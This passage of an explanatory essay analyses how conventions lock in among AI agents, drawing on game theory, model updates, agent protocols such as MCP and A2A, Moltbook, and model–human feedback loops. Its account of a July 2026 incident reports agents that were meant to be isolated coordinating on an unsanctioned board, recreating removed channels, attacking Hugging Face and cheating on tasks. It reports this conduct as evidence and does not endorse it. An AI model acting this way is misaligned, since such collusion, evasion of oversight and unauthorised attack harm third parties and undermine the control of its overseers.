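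The effective number of independent choosers is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For these three models it is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6.

In this example, the three developers release new versions in the same rounds. Each normally picks the format that earns more at the current shares, ignoring its own effect on them, but 5 percent of the time it mistakenly picks the other format for an unrelated reason. From universal B, the share of A passes 60 percent only if the developer of the largest model and at least one other developer pick A by mistake, which happens about once in 205 rounds. From universal A, a mistake by the developer of the largest model is enough, and the population moves to B about once in 19 rounds. With four rounds a year, B lasts about 51 years on average and A about five. If the million agents instead erred independently at the same rate, about 50,000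 would err in each round, give or take a few hundred, and the population would in practice never leave either convention.

Developers may not choose independently, because they train on similar text and read the same documentation. If a shared cause makes all three pick the wrong format in 2 percent of rounds, the average stay at B falls from 205 rounds to about 40.

Few published figures show how agents divide among models. One exception comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one internal model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. If no other model took part, the effective number of models was about 1.1.

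Agents that share a model can still behave differently. In the naming game, copies of one model used different words because their memories differed, and the OpenAI agents took on different jobs. The effective number of 2.6 therefore applies to defaults that come with a release. For habits that agents keep in their prompts or memories, the number of independent choosers is between 2.6 and a million. Andrea Baronchelli, a coauthor of the naming-game studies, suggests in *AI: the swarm is here* that similar agents may amplify the same error, while different ones may correct one another or fail to coordinate.

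### Updates that move everyone at once

In the replicator-mutator equation, a population moving from one convention to the other passes through every intermediate share. A model release can skip most of these shares by switching many agents at once. A developer whose model runs more than 40 percent of all agents can end universal use of A, the better convention, with one update, but ending universal use of B this way takes more than 60 percent. A developer with a share between 40 and 60 percent can therefore destroy A by accident and can't restore it alone once the other agents have switched to B.

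The developer has some time to reverse a faulty update. Suppose that everyone uses A and the update switches a model with 45 percent of the agents to B. The other agents begin to follow, because A's share has fallen to 55 percent, below the 60 percent it needs to survive. If the developer repairs the update, A recovers only if at least 27 percent of the other agents still use it at that point. Call the time in which an average agent reconsiders once a revision period. The developer then has about 1.3 revision periods if the other agents choose the best reply and about 2.9 if they copy. If agents reconsider weekly, that is between nine days and three weeks.

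Gradual rollouts are a sensible precaution against ordinary faults, but they favour whichever convention is already in place. Suppose a developer tests format A on 10 percent of the agents in a population that uses B. The test agents earn 0.4 on average and the rest earn 2.9, so the developer will probably reject A, even though every agent would earn 4 if they all used it. A trial of B in a population that uses A would fail in the same way. To measure what agents would earn if they all used A, the developer has to test it on a group of agents that deal only with one another.

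### Planned switches

In the theory, a population can leave an inferior convention only if enough agents happen to switch to a better one by mistake or as an experiment. Agents that can talk to one another could instead coordinate a switch. For example, each of 1,000 agents could promise to adopt A as soon as 650 have made the same promise. No agent risks anything before then, and afterwards A earns more than B.

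Such promises are credible in the running example. An agent that intends to keep using B earns 3 from a partner that uses B but only 2 from one that uses A, so it has no reason to persuade others to use A. In the social dilemma version, it would earn 5 from a partner that uses A, so it would gain from false promises and talk alone would achieve little.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, documents communication among agents on about this scale. It describes the July incident, which began during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They shared discoveries and divided up work, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.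 They also developed coordination norms, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but these norms did not always prevent conflicts.

The agents could change direction together quickly. After one shared a discovery about Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects within hours, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. Another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one, but the agents used it far less, so an early start did not decide which board they adopted. According to Baronchelli, when OpenAI removed a channel, the agents created another.

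Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This matters for lock-in because the first users of a better convention earn less than everyone else. Agents that accept such losses for the group can act as a committed minority without an operator assigning them that role.

The incident is evidence that the agents communicated and coordinated quickly, but not that they escaped an inferior convention. METR did not compare the payoffs of two conventions, and many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, which gave them a common interest in cheating. METR also had to leave much of the transcript analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

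### Payoffs that change

New tools, prices and rules will probably change the payoffs before chance moves a large population away from B. If a platform charges 1 unit for each exchange in which an agent uses B, the tipping share falls from 60 to 40 percent and the barrier out of B falls from 0.9Ns to 0.4Ns. For 1,000 agents, this shortens the expected wait about 150-fold. With a charge above 3 units, B is no longer stable. The platform can drop the charge once more than 60 percent of agents use A.

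Payoffs also depend on the software around a model. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, ran the same task under seven scaffoldings, the programs that connect a model to its tools. One small model completed the task under all of them, but its cost varied 139-fold. A scaffolding update could therefore change a convention's payoff by far more than most of the differences in the running example.

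Some changes strengthen the existing convention. Alier Forment and colleagues discuss Steinberger's argument that models handle command-line programs well because their training data includes decades of manuals and tutorials, whereas descriptions of AI tools are newer and rarer. By the same reasoning, a widely used convention becomes easier for later models to use, just as Arthur's technologies became more valuable with adoption. If familiarity raised the payoff when every agent uses B from 3 to 3.5, a population of 1,000 agents would be expected to stay at B roughly eight times as long.

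### Agent protocols

Communication protocols are the clearest real conventions among AI agents. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets independent agents find one another and delegate tasks. Each protocol is useful only if the system at the other end also supports it.

Adoption has been fast. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for MCP, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads have grown fourfold this year. One project may download the same package many times, so these figures do not measure the number of users or agents. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150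 organisations supported A2A after its first year.

A small number of organisations can coordinate changes to these standards. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since December 2025. A rival standard, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), merged into A2A by agreement in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

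MCP itself is going through a planned switch. Its July 2026 version no longer relies on sessions, in which a server keeps track of a continuing connection. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers whose software depends on sessions have to rewrite it, and features marked for removal will keep working for at least twelve months. The Agentic AI Foundation says that before this there was no formal policy and incompatible changes could arrive without warning. MCP's maintainers can therefore replace parts of the standard while most of its users stay with it, which blind mutation would hardly ever achieve. But the twelve months are not over, so it is too early to say how completely users will move.

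Supporting two standards lowers the barrier between them. Suppose an agent in the running example can use both formats, choosing A with any partner that understands it and B with the rest, and that this reduces its payoff by k per exchange. If a share z of the population is bilingual and the rest use only B, a bilingual agent earns 3 + z − k and a B-agent earns 3, so the tipping share is k. The barrier is then k²/2, which is 0.005 when k is 0.1, compared with 0.9 without bilingual agents. Once everyone is bilingual, an agent that uses only A earns 4 instead of 3.9, so support for B can disappear too. If k is above 1, however, a bilingual agent always earns less than a B-agent.

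A2A's first stable version, from March 2026, includes this kind of negotiation between versions. Translation can also connect different protocols. In *Which LLM MultiAgent Protocol to Choose?*, Du, Su and colleagues built adapters that convert messages between A2A, ACP and two other protocols without changing their content. A program that chose a protocol for each part of a system slightly outperformed A2A alone on questions about documents, with a success score of 9.90 against 9.29. It also cut recovery time after failures from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds. Where translation is this easy, the group has little reason to settle on one protocol.

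### Has anyone shown the leading protocol to be inferior?

The strongest evidence against MCP is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 729 tasks on three business platforms. Across four models, agents with ready-made tools supplied through MCP completed 33 to 39 percent of the tasks, while agents that wrote their own terminal commands completed 73 to 79 percent.

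Bechard and colleagues attribute the gap to the tools, not the protocol. On one platform, agents with 83 specialised tools had success rates of only 12 to 19 percent because the tools didn't cover many of the tasks. On another, agents with seven general tools had success rates of 56 to 69 percent. A third group of agents operated a web browser through controls provided by an MCP server and completed 69 to 80 percent of all tasks. If the protocol had caused the failures, it should have lowered this group's success rates too.

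In other comparisons, neither MCP nor the command line was consistently better. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave models the same operations either as MCP tools or as typed commands. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 percent with MCP and 56.7 percent with commands on simulated household tasks, but 64.4 percent with MCP and 59.5 percent with commands on online shopping. In the study by Alier Forment and colleagues, on a single software task, MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command line. Failures were equally common with both, though the failed MCP runs accounted for a larger share of the money spent.

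Two scaffoldings in that study do not support MCP. They completed every run and cost between a twenty-eighth and a fifth as much as the other scaffoldings did when run without MCP. An agent could therefore do this task without MCP and lose nothing, whatever other agents used. If MCP is worse for such work, developers can stop using it there, so the problem is not lock-in. An agent that needs a service available only through MCP cannot drop MCP in this way.

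Comparisons of protocols for communication among agents are also inconclusive. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, built the same team of agents with each protocol. The MCP version was simpler, but its developers had to write their own code to track conversations and tasks, which A2A provides. The researchers do not claim that either protocol is better in general. In the tests by Du and colleagues, A2A scored highest for success on document questions, at 9.29 against 7.28 for the next best protocol, while ACP had the shortest average delay under heavy traffic.

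The claim that agents are locked into an inferior protocol is unproven, because nobody has measured what agents would earn if they all moved to another protocol, or what an agent would lose by moving alone.

### Interaction on Moltbook

In the basic theory, any agent can meet any other. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of how agents interact outside experiments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms across community boundaries. This fits the earlier results on clustered networks, where several conventions can coexist.

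*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10 percent of posts on the site received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. If agents copied posts in proportion to their upvotes, the effective number of posts would be at most about 11 percent of the actual number. Chance would then matter more than the site's size suggests, and a few prominent posts could spread a new norm, much as committed agents at the hubs of a network can.

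It is less clear whether the agents really interact. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two explanations for the activity on Moltbook. The posts may imitate human online behaviour only superficially, without sustained exchange, or agents may socialise very differently from people. Researchers also disagree about who takes part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site without human participants, whereas *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) describes one that agents and people share. If agents seldom answer one another, or if people steer them, a shared style may be unrelated to coordination.

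### Feedback between models and people

The theory also treats the agents as a closed population, but models learn from what people write, and people learn from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this loop can entrench false beliefs. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people and one language model estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own measurements and also consult the language model, which combines all their estimates. The people treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier views, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

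Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the model's, where 1 means full trust. The group settles on a false value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise finds the true one. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, and an authority that summarised those opinions for them. Opinions ended up close to one extreme on all four topics they tried. But the instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority, so the result shows only that such a feedback loop can make opinions converge.

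For evidence from real use, they analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models, measuring the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new GPT version replaced an old one. But over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. They also tracked individual heavy users, and all six versions of this test found that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary because something else may have changed on the same dates.

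Nobody in this model earns more by sharing the majority's belief, so a false belief there is not an inferior convention. The loop could still affect conventions by making mutation depend on what is already common. If nearly all agents use B, the next model's training data contain few examples of A, and that model may try A less often. When mutation is rare, the expected time spent at B is inversely proportional to the mutation rate v, so if v halved at each release, that time would be about a thousand times as long after ten releases.

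### Effects on lock-in

| Assumption in the theory | Evidence from deployment | Effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revise independently | One model did most of the work in the July incident (Greenblatt) | Shorter stays at both conventions if defaults come with a release |
| Changes are small and rare | A developer can change all agents on a model together | One update can end lock-in or cause it, while gradual testing preserves the current convention |
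| Mutation is blind | Agents communicated and changed direction within hours (METR), and MCP's maintainers planned an incompatible version | Weaker if those who plan want the better convention |
| Payoffs are fixed | Costs varied 139-fold with the scaffolding (Alier Forment and colleagues), and adapters translate between protocols (Du and colleagues) | Weaker with cheap translation, stronger if models become more familiar with the existing convention |
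| Any agent may meet any other | Moltbook communities have their own norms (Feng and colleagues) | Several conventions can coexist, and prominent agents can start a change |
| The population is closed | Diversity trends turned downwards at model updates, on preliminary evidence (Qiu and colleagues) | Stronger if alternatives disappear from training data |
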